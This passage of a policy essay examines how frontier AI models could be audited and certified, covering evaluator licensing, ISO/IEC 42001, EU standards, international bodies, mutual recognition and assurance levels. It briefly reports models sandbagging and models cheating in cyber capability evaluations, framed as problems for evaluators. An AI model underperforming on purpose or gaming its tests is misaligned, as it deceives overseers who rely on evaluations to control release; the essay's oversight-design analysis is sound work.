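American accounting shows how much work it takes to supervise licensed auditors. Arthur Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. The Transparency Coalition cites this as proof that auditors have their reputation at stake, but the risk of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts. Congress concluded that reputation was not enough and in 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board,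 which inspects a selection of completed audits and can fine or bar firms. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in nearly half of the audits reviewed. The share across all audits is lower because the board chooses riskier ones to inspect, but these failures occurred in a mature profession with detailed standards and regular inspections.

Supervision also gives the government power over IVOs' findings. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who grants and revokes licences, and in 2026 the White House removed CAISI's director after four days in the post. An IVO whose business depended on one official's approval might hesitate to criticise a developer that the administration favoured, or to clear one that it disliked. The *FRONTIER Act* improves on the June draft by dropping a catch-all ground for revoking licences. A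 fixed term for the Under Secretary and a right of appeal for IVOs would do more to protect IVOs' independence.

### Competition between auditors

Hadfield and Clark were right that rival auditors may find better methods than a single agency would. Nobody yet knows the best way to test whether a model will deceive its developer, and several teams trying different approaches are more likely to find it than one team. If one team misses a danger, another may catch it. Both federal bills encourage auditors to develop better methods by letting each applicant propose its own and by revoking the licence of an IVO whose methods have become obsolete.

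But auditors improve whatever their customers reward. A developer selling its model to nervous banks may prefer a strict auditor that the banks trust, while a developer that is late with a release and needs only to satisfy the law has reason to prefer a quick and lenient one. Most developers will probably be in both positions at different times, and pressure from a competitor makes the second more likely.

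Increased competition among credit rating agencies made ratings less useful, because the companies being rated chose the agencies. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, studied the rise of a third large agency, Fitch, which had gained ground on Moody's and Standard & Poor's at different speeds in different industries. Where Fitch had grown most, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

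The Gujarat reform suggests a way to keep useful competition among auditors, who could earn more by being accurate and had no client to please. For AI audits, the Under Secretary could give more assignments to IVOs whose findings held up in repeat tests, or that had found serious problems others had missed. IVOs would then compete to find faults rather than overlook them. They might exaggerate small problems to look thorough, so the repeat tests would also have to count false alarms.

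Such a system needs enough IVOs to compare, and there may not be enough for years. The *FRONTIER Act* would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs there are, how much work they can take on and how independent they are of the industry. If those reports also included how often developers replaced an IVO after a critical assessment, they would give the first real estimate of *q*.

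## International standards and certification

If the US Commerce Department licensed an auditor, a buyer in Berlin or Tokyo would know only that American officials trusted that auditor. Developers usually release a model in most of the world at once, so every other government must either rely on the American evaluation or repeat it. International standards and certificates make it easier to rely on someone else's work, as they have for ships, aircraft and electrical goods. However, some widely accepted certificates guarantee much less than buyers think.

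### From proposal to certificate

ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint subcommittee that they set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute, and companies take part by sending employees as experts. A standard passes through four main stages:

1. A member proposes it. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must agree, and four or five of them must promise to supply experts.
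2. A working group drafts the text and revises it until the committee reaches consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important points.
3. National bodies have 12 weeks to vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. If the text then changes in substance, the members vote again. ISO and IEC publish the result.

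Developing an international standard commonly takes about three years. Each country has one vote, but the companies and governments that can pay experts to attend years of meetings write most of the text.

Private certification firms, not ISO itself, audit companies and issue certificates, and national accreditation bodies check those firms. Accreditation bodies in many countries have agreed to treat each other's approvals as equivalent, so a customer in Seoul may accept a certificate from a firm in Florida. Governments don't have to accept these certificates unless a law or treaty requires it.

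### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It describes a management system, the policies and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, review its own performance and correct faults. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation may leave some out if it explains why. To certify an organisation, auditors read its documents, interview staff and sample its records. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

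The standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities and prescribes no test of its safeguards. A company could follow a careful procedure, decide that a high risk was acceptable, write down its reasons and keep its certificate.

Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman in January 2025, well before it trained Fable 5. Such a certificate could not have settled the June 2026 dispute over the model, because only tests could show whether Amazon's prompts gave attackers anything new.

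*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes two common ways for certification to fail. A company may display the certification symbol without changing what it does, or it may meet every requirement without the programme achieving its goal. Yearly audits under ISO/IEC 42001 reduce the first risk but do little about the second, because the standard lets each company set most of its own goals.

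ISO certification still has some use, because anyone who wants to know why a developer released a model needs the records that a management system produces. METR's audit of Anthropic depended on internal evidence of this kind. But a buyer would be wrong to read "ISO certified" as "tested and found safe".

### The European route

In the European Union a technical standard can have legal force. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write one, checks the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, though an authority can rebut this with evidence. A company may ignore the standard, but must then show in some other way that it complies.

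This gives private committees considerable influence over what the law means in practice. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has a strong interest in free access to them. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

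The AI standards are also very late. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025. The organisations missed the deadline, and in late 2025 they shortened their own procedures in the hope of finishing the main standards by the end of 2026. The delay was one reason why the EU changed the law itself. Its new dates appear in Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*:

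| Type of high-risk AI system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in eight listed fields, such as hiring, education and biometrics | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The requirements for the eight fields stay the same. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels only gained time. That is fair as a criticism of the requirements, which Raposo considers excessive. But the standards needed more time because companies can't follow unfinished standards.

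European standards, not only those for AI, take six years on average, and the Commission wants to reduce this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Under its October 2026 proposal, the Commission would set clearer deadlines, let companies use interim drafts and accept specifications from other organisations. It could also fall back on "common specifications" when a standard was not ready. Developers would still release several generations of frontier models in four years.

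The standards the Commission requested in 2023 concern high-risk uses, so they wouldn't cover how to test whether a frontier model can help build a biological weapon. For general-purpose models, the AI Act lets developers rely on a code of practice until harmonised standards exist. Independent experts wrote the code in less than a year, much faster than a standards committee. Most of the large developers signed it, though Meta refused. Following the code helps a developer show compliance but doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that following harmonised standards would.

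Some products also need approval from a notified body, a certifier that a member state has designated and reported to the Commission. The body's certificate is valid throughout the EU. Makers of most high-risk AI systems can assess their own products. The main exception is biometrics, where a maker must use a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards. AI in a product such as a medical device generally follows that product's assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body.

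### The PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to at least 300,000 women in about 65 countries. Its notified body, the large German certifier TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system and the design of its implants. For years PIP filled most of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in the approved design. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

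TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so employees could hide the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. TÜV never tested the implants or examined the business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel.

The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the law of the time to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records. They had to act only if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements. German courts rejected a victim's claim against TÜV, but a French appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

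The breast implant maker PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV, and a dishonest company can deceive a government inspector too. But TÜV was mainly examining PIP's quality system, through documents the company supplied, while patients and surgeons believed somebody had checked the implants. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers a company's management system rather than its products, so it could create the same false confidence in AI.

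In 2017, the EU tightened its rules for certifying medical devices. Certifiers, known as notified bodies, must visit each manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and test samples of its devices. Many certifiers did not seek approval under the stricter law or were slow to obtain it, and manufacturers waited so long for certificates that in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028. A government that sets high standards for AI certifiers could easily face a similar shortage.

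AI evaluators could carry out unannounced checks more cheaply than medical inspectors can. An evaluator could open an ordinary customer account and test the model the public uses, without telling the developer which account was the evaluator's. This would reveal whether the developer had weakened the safeguards after certification, but not what it was doing with unreleased models.

### Certifying countries

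In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose certifying countries instead of developers and leaving national regulators to inspect the developers. Most of the group came from universities and research institutes, but two worked for Microsoft.

Under one proposal, an International AI Organization would write minimum standards for how countries regulate frontier AI. It would then check whether each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. A country might, for example, have to license models trained with more than 10^24 calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Many models have passed that training threshold since 2023, which illustrates why the proposal calls for such thresholds to be revised regularly.

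Participating countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The organisation could also make these restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country that failed to impose them would lose its own certificate. Without this rule, each country would normally hope that others would take on the burden of punishing violators. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could fall apart if a few large markets left.

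The plan borrows from bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. None of them can punish a country itself.

| Body | What it checks | What happens after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well a country supervises its airlines, airports and aircraft | Other countries can bar its airlines |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Whether a country carries out the international shipping rules | Ports elsewhere can detain its ships or turn them away |
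| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | A country's laws against money laundering, and whether they work | The FATF puts it on a "grey" or "black" list, and foreign banks become wary |

It is hard to tell how much ICAO and the FATF have achieved, despite their impressive figures. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. But aircraft also became much more reliable over those 75 years. The share of countries that complied with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but a country can pass the recommended laws without catching many money launderers. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the FATF's effect on crime is hard to measure.

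The strongest reason to certify countries rather than companies is secrecy. An international inspector with full access to every leading developer could leak their methods, and some governments would try to place spies among the inspectors. If American officials inspected American companies, most of the secrets could stay in the United States. The international organisation could inspect companies on request for countries too small to run their own AI regulator.

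Import restrictions are the weakest part, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a washing machine with the help of a Chinese open model running on a local computer. Participating countries could more easily block a foreign company from selling online access to its model.

A country with a good regulator can also approve an unsafe product. The US aviation regulator was one of the most respected in the world when it certified the 737 MAX. An ICAO audit examines the regulator's laws, staff and procedures, so it wouldn't normally have found a fault in one aircraft's software. A scheme that certifies countries would therefore also need some sharing of test results on individual AI models.

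### Altman's forum

Altman (2026) proposes a forum led by the United States that would set safety standards and publish neutral analysis of what AI can do and how dangerous it is. Government representatives and independent technical experts would take part. He described the plan in the *Financial Times* about two weeks after attending the G7 summit in France in June 2026. This summary draws on an Arabic translation of the article, *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*.

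Countries would become members by following the forum's rules. Companies in those countries would undergo regular audits and certification, and in return would get reliable access to advanced AI systems. The forum could also restrain developers when commercial pressure pushed them towards an unsafe race. Altman suggests starting with the G7 countries. He warns that without global standards, the only option left might be for each country to impose severe restrictions on its own.

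In September, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). The same week, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for a way to fit national and international standards together, with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. OpenAI again wanted the United States to lead.

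Access to American models is a strong incentive to join the forum as long as those models are the best. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to them within two weeks of Altman's article, and a government that can use a good open model loses less by staying out of the forum. Access also has to be dependable, and in June the US government cut off every foreign user of Fable 5, including those in allied countries, without publicly explaining why. Other countries would probably want the forum to bind the US as well before they changed their laws to join.

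OpenAI would gain commercially, since it sells the systems members would get access to. Altman writes that elected representatives, rather than a handful of companies in San Francisco, should make the rules. He doesn't explain how the forum would reach decisions or who could overrule the United States, details that would show how committed he is to that principle.

### What the International Atomic Energy Agency can do

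Axios summarised Altman's plan as "an IAEA for AI". The plan does offer a bargain like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promised countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they accepted checks that they were not using it for weapons. Altman stresses that rivals can create such a body, since governments founded the IAEA early in the Cold War.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has limited powers. It doesn't license reactors and can't enter a country without that country's agreement. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let inspectors verify the declarations. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises have no such duty and have voluntarily opened only some civilian sites to inspectors. If inspectors find a violation, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security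 Council, where any of those five states can veto a response.

Nuclear inspections have uncovered a good deal, but they have serious limits. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme beside the sites it had declared, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many countries then accepted a protocol that gave inspectors wider access. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

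Copying the nuclear inspection system exactly for AI would exempt the countries that most need inspection. The United States and China train nearly all frontier models, and they would be treated like the nuclear-weapon states. Inspectors can also count and seal uranium, whereas anyone who steals a model can copy it in hours. Trager and colleagues add that the Security Council is too politicised, and its procedure too slow, for a technology that changes so quickly.

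Two features of the agency do deserve copying. Its board reserves seats for whichever ten members are currently most advanced in nuclear technology, which gives powerful countries a reason to take part without making any country's seat permanent. The agency also learned to use intelligence that governments were afraid to share. It restricted this material to a few staff, punished leaks and kept the ability to verify the information independently. An AI body would need similar rules for classified tests.

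### What the government institutes have agreed

The international network of government AI institutes is the closest to a working international evaluator. It began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy.

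The members agreed at the start that risk assessments should, among other things, be transparent, comprehensive and reproducible. In the network's first joint testing exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same kinds of test on an open model from Meta and found that small differences in method could change the scores. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports that Korea and Singapore have more recently tested whether AI agents leak data. In late 2025 the network changed its name to emphasise measurement and evaluation instead of safety.

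These agreements are modest. The network issues no certificates, and no member has promised to accept another's findings or to block a model that another has found dangerous. But the first exercise showed that two competent institutes can get different scores for the same model. Any certification scheme would have to solve this problem, because a developer might fail in one country and pass in another only because the two countries wrote their prompts differently.

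Other groups are working on related problems:

- The G7, under Japan's leadership, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers in 2023. The OECD runs a reporting system in which companies describe how they follow it. This makes their practices easier to compare but involves no outside test.
- China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat. China emphasised sharing technology with developing countries, which gives them a reason to join that a network of testers can't offer.
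- Singapore has proposed a UN convention. Conventions bind only the countries that ratify them, and ratification can take years.
- The United Nations held the first full session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 and will hold the next in New York in May 2027, according to Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026).

CEPA fears a patchwork of overlapping evaluations with confusing standards. It recommends Britain's AI institute as the best place for an independent review, because both Washington and Brussels respect it. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA he doubts any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

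A deal between the largest powers would matter more than another forum. Ruberry (2026) notes in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* that in September the United States was cautiously discussing AI with China, including a possible hotline. By late November, officials in Brussels hoped for a global agreement after the American midterm elections, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

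### Wide acceptance and slow consensus

More countries will accept a standard if more of them helped to write it, but every additional participant can object to the draft. Trager and colleagues see a similar trade-off between private bodies and governments. ICANN, the non-profit that manages the internet's domain names, works efficiently, but governments that want more influence often question its legitimacy. Bodies with broad government oversight have more legitimacy and usually move more slowly.

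Governments can reach consensus quickly when they want a result. In 1944, representatives of 52 countries took little more than a month to negotiate the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). But they agreed on an institution and some general principles, and the detailed technical standards came later. They also shared an interest in planes being able to land safely anywhere. By contrast, the United States and China each hope to lead in AI, and each would worry that a common test could slow its own companies or reveal their methods.

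A smaller club of countries can move faster, and its members will share more secrets with each other. Trager and colleagues think that a club could set strict rules for itself while a wider group agreed on a minimum. But outsiders may treat the club's standard as its members' foreign policy. China, whose developers make the best open models, would have little reason to accept tests that the G7 wrote without it.

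The slowness of standards bodies would be less of a problem if they wrote only the rules that rarely need to change. Cihon and colleagues recommend basing certification on criteria that will stay relevant, such as staff training, and adjusting the technical criteria as AI changes. An ISO committee could reasonably spend three years on how evaluators should record tests, protect developers' secrets and report uncertainty. Government institutes could replace the tests every few months and publish which version they had used. The US standards agency is also trying to shorten the first stage of standard-setting by preparing "zero drafts" for the formal committees to work from.

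The division is imperfect because a committee that controls the format of a report can still influence which dangers evaluators look for. But an out-of-date reporting format does much less harm than an out-of-date test of whether a model can help someone develop biological weapons.

### When certification becomes a trade barrier

A country can use safety certification to protect its own companies from foreign competition. It might let only domestic laboratories do the tests, make foreign companies wait longer for approval, or require them to reveal trade secrets.

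In 2003 China announced that all Wi-Fi devices sold in the country must use a Chinese encryption standard called WAPI. Only a small group of Chinese companies received the details of the encryption, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with potential competitors. China had a real argument for the rule, because the international Wi-Fi standard of the time had well-known security flaws. After American protests, it postponed the rule indefinitely in 2004. Two years later it asked ISO and IEC to adopt WAPI, but their national member bodies voted for a rival standard.

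The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is meant to distinguish genuine safety rules from disguised protectionism. A country may require tests and certificates for legitimate aims, including safety and national security, but it must treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones and restrict trade no more than necessary. The country should normally base its rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, publish most drafts for comment and, where possible, accept foreign test results that are as reliable as its own.

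Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country's rule is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows a relevant international standard. The first widely accepted standard for evaluating frontier models would therefore have legal value even if it were voluntary, because countries that adopted it could defend their rules more easily.

Trager and colleagues think that import controls on uncertified AI would probably be lawful under WTO rules. WTO judges would consider how important the aim was, how much the controls contributed to it, how far they restricted trade and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Protecting people from a catastrophe would clearly count as important. Proving that the controls contribute to that aim would be harder, because the government would have to show that its test detects dangerous models,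 and evaluators still disagree about how to test for some risks.

The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade covers goods, but most customers use a frontier model as an online service. WTO rules for services are looser on technical standards, and lawyers still debate how they apply to AI. Governments can also invoke the national security exception. A WTO panel decided in 2019 that it may review such claims, but the United States has never accepted that view. The WTO's appeal court stopped working the same year because the United States blocked the appointment of judges, so a government that loses a case can often leave it unresolved by appealing. Trade rules may lead honest governments to write better AI laws, but they probably won't stop a powerful government from protecting its own developers.

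### Mutual recognition

Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries accept each other's certificates or test results. In the most common kind, a European laboratory, for example, tests a product against American rules and the United States accepts the result, so the manufacturer avoids a second test. A more ambitious kind treats the two countries' rules as equivalent, so the product has to meet only one set.

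Avoiding duplicate tests would spare developers long delays. If five countries each tested a model for 30 days, one after another, its release could be delayed by five months. The International Electrotechnical Commission's international schemes show that this duplication is avoidable. Certifiers in these schemes review each other's work, and participating countries may not repeat the tests, according to Trager and colleagues. The review is essential because it gives each country a reason to trust laboratories it doesn't control.

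Without it, a developer could choose the weakest evaluator. Suppose evaluators in three countries would detect a dangerous flaw with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The table compares three arrangements, assuming that the evaluators' mistakes are independent and that every country acts on a flaw that any evaluator finds.

| Arrangement | Number of evaluations | Chance that the flaw goes unnoticed |
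|---|---|---|
| Each country tests the model | 3 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 |
| Mutual recognition, and the developer chooses the weakest evaluator | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mutual recognition, and the agreement assigns the strongest evaluator | 1 | 0.10 |

Real evaluators often use similar tests and would miss some of the same flaws, so the chance that three evaluations all miss a flaw would be higher than 0.01. Together, the three would still usually find more flaws than a single evaluation by the weakest institute.

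A 2012 investigation into European medical devices showed that companies can find the weakest certifier. Journalists from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph*, posing as a manufacturer, invented a hip implant with the same faults as one that had been recalled. They found a notified body, as the EU calls its device certifiers, that was prepared to approve the implant, which would have allowed it to be sold throughout the EU.

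The 737 MAX crashes exposed the same weakness between governments. Other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the aircraft. Recognising another regulator's approvals had saved a great deal of duplicate work for decades, but it also let the FAA's mistake spread around the world. After the second crash, China and then the EU grounded the plane before the United States did. European regulators later did their own detailed review and returned it to service in January 2021, two months after the FAA, with some additional conditions.

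The United States and the EU have tried mutual recognition on a large scale under a 1998 agreement, with mixed results. The agreement failed for electrical safety. OSHA insisted on approving European laboratories by its own procedure, and the EU suspended the electrical safety part in 2003. The two sides made little progress on inspections of medicine factories until 2017, when they agreed that the American regulator would assess each EU country's inspectors before relying on them. The regulator had accepted the inspectors of all 28 EU countries by July 2019.

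Governments could recognise each other's tests of frontier models in a similar way. Two institutes in the network could test the same model separately and compare their findings. Once their results for a particular risk agreed often enough, each could accept the other's results for that risk. Britain's institute might earn recognition for its cybersecurity tests long before it earned recognition for its tests of loss of control. Each country would keep the right to reopen a case when new evidence appeared, and would decide for itself whether the result justified blocking the model.

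## Access, staff and time: what an evaluator needs for a reliable finding

One government can rely on another's test of a model only if the test was sound, which depends on what the evaluators could see, how skilled they were and how long they had. Suppose a developer wants to release a model in 30 days, and an evaluator has to find out whether it would let someone with little training break into a company's network.

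### Choosing the question

The evaluator first has to turn a general worry into a claim that evidence could refute, for example, that a novice using the model can't get past ordinary corporate defences. The Center for Democracy and Technology finds little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise, so two competent bodies could start from different claims. Government agencies have an advantage here because intelligence services know something about what real attackers are trying to do.

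The evaluator also has to know which systems exist. A developer usually runs many versions of a model, including early copies for partners, versions for single customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that a favourable finding about the best-behaved version can be true and still mislead people about the company. An agency that can demand documents can ask for a complete list, while an evaluator who works by invitation has to trust the list the developer provides.

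Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to choose their own measures of success and write them down before seeing any results, as scientists do when they register a study in advance. Otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that a worrying score was acceptable.

### Four kinds of access

| Access | What the evaluator can do | A claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send requests and read the answers, as customers do | "We got the model to write a working attack" |
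| A model without its safeguards | Do the same with refusals and filters reduced or removed | "If the safeguards failed, the model could help an attacker this much" |
| Internals | Examine or alter the model's parameters and the activity inside it | "We found no sign that the model was underperforming on purpose" |
| Company records | Read training logs, incident reports and accounts of computing power, and interview staff | "The developer followed its own release procedure" |

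Evaluators who can only query a model can prove that a danger exists, but they will struggle to rule one out. Suppose they send 1,000 randomly chosen attack requests and the safeguards stop every one. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.003. (After *n* attempts without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.) The evaluators can be fairly confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such requests get through, but a service that received ten million of these a month could still answer up to 30,000. Real attackers succeed more often because they don't choose requests at random and they repeat whatever works.

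Testing the model without its safeguards gives an upper limit on the danger. If the model can't help a novice break into the network even then, the quality of the safeguards hardly matters for this question. If it can, the case for release depends on the safeguards, and the evaluator should spend the remaining time attacking them.

Access to a model's internals matters when its answers may be misleading. Some models could score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Further training or examining the model's internal activity may reveal the hidden ability. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users at the end of 2025.

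Only records and interviews can support claims about the company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to staff matters more than access to documents. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. That is an exaggeration, but auditors do need someone to explain which documents matter.

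CAISI and UK AISI already receive models with reduced safeguards, but only because developers agree. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that British access resumed only after 17 days. In the imaginary case, that delay would use up more than half the time before release. The European Commission can demand access by law, and auditors licensed under the *FRONTIER Act* would have a similar right. A body funded by developers could write access into its membership terms, which is probably the quickest route, though a developer that joined voluntarily could leave.

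### Protecting the developer's secrets and the evaluator's tests

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, since anyone who steals a model can use it as well as they can. Brundage and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from other industries, such as having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices. Companies considering a merger often use a "clean team", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest. Special hardware could also let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

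Evaluators' tests need protection too. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep or train on test questions without permission. Evaluators can also plant distinctive text among the questions and later check whether a new model has learned it.

Working on company premises may also make evaluators less independent. In a September essay Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access at Anthropic comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could publish their findings, although Anthropic could redact proprietary or security-sensitive details. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because evaluators would come to see the staff as colleagues. Evaluators could reduce this risk by rotating people between companies and asking someone who had never worked on site to review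 each report.

### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical time | Main access | What the audit can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, filters on and off, some documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
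| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Partial access to internals, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Full access to models, staff and decisions | Collusion, and tampering with hardware or monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

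The cost figures are loose estimates. The first two levels can catch mistakes, but they largely assume an honest developer. An AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts what the company says about itself, while an AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that it is examining the model on sale. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for cases where neither side trusts the other, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China.

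A level describes how sure the auditor is of the conclusion, not how safe the model is. An auditor could be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Developers will be tempted to advertise the level as if it were a safety grade, so a certificate should always show the auditor's conclusion beside it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier models and AAL-2 as an early goal for the most advanced developers. The hypothetical 30-day review could reach only AAL-1. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, had several features of AAL-2. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if large investments began soon, so nobody could yet comply with a law that required either level.

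### Building the tests

In the imaginary case, the evaluators need realistic networks to attack, people who know how intrusions work, and tasks that were not in the model's training data. Because the claim is about novices, the best method would be to randomly assign some novices to use the model and others to use only ordinary tools, then compare how far each group gets. Recruiting and training enough people for such a trial could easily take up the whole 30 days, so evaluators should prepare it before a model arrives.

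Public bodies often share this work with private firms. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sought an outside partner through a tender, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI*. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that CAISSI, formerly CAISI, worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a test that should help government agencies judge chemical risks. NIST has also set up a platform that grades models in selected fields on exclusive data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

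Shared tools reduce evaluators' work. UK AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Government agencies are clearly in the best position to run secret tests of weapons-related capabilities. A body funded by developers could probably build large public tests fastest, since its members have the engineers.

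### Running them

An AI agent can keep trying new approaches to a task for a long time, and each attempt uses computing power, so the evaluator has to decide when to stop it. The AI Security Institute ran frontier models with large computing budgets on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic work and healthcare, and found that tests with a fixed budget can systematically understate what agents can do.

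In cybersecurity tests, larger budgets raised the success rates of both older and newer models, but the newer models kept improving at budgets where the older ones had begun to level off. A cheap test can therefore make a new model look closer in ability to its predecessor than it is. An evaluator who spends only $100 can't tell what a criminal gang could do with $10,000. UK AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

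Developers have the most computing power, so a body they fund could get it easily. Among public evaluators, UK AISI is unusually well supplied, with priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of government computing resources. Smaller evaluators often depend on free use of the developer's systems. Every report should state the computing budget, because two scores are hard to compare if one agent could work ten times as long as the other.

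### Interpreting and reporting the results

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, but it may also mean that the model refused, a tool broke or the budget ran out. High scores can also mislead. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer somewhere instead of carrying out the attack, its score overstates the skill being tested, though the cheating may itself be a concern. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of what the agent did, which takes skilled people far longer than calculating a score. Specialist groups such as METR and the larger government institutes have the most practice at this.

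Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning, and to list anything the evaluators left out or could not see. The developer should be able to correct factual errors and have its objections recorded. A careful AAL-1 report on the imaginary model might conclude that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the model could reliably help a novice, which journalists and sales staff will be tempted to shorten to "safe".

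An evaluator that controls what it publishes is best placed at this stage. UK AISI has that control, while CAISI has stopped publishing its results and METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions.

### Staff, pay and budgets

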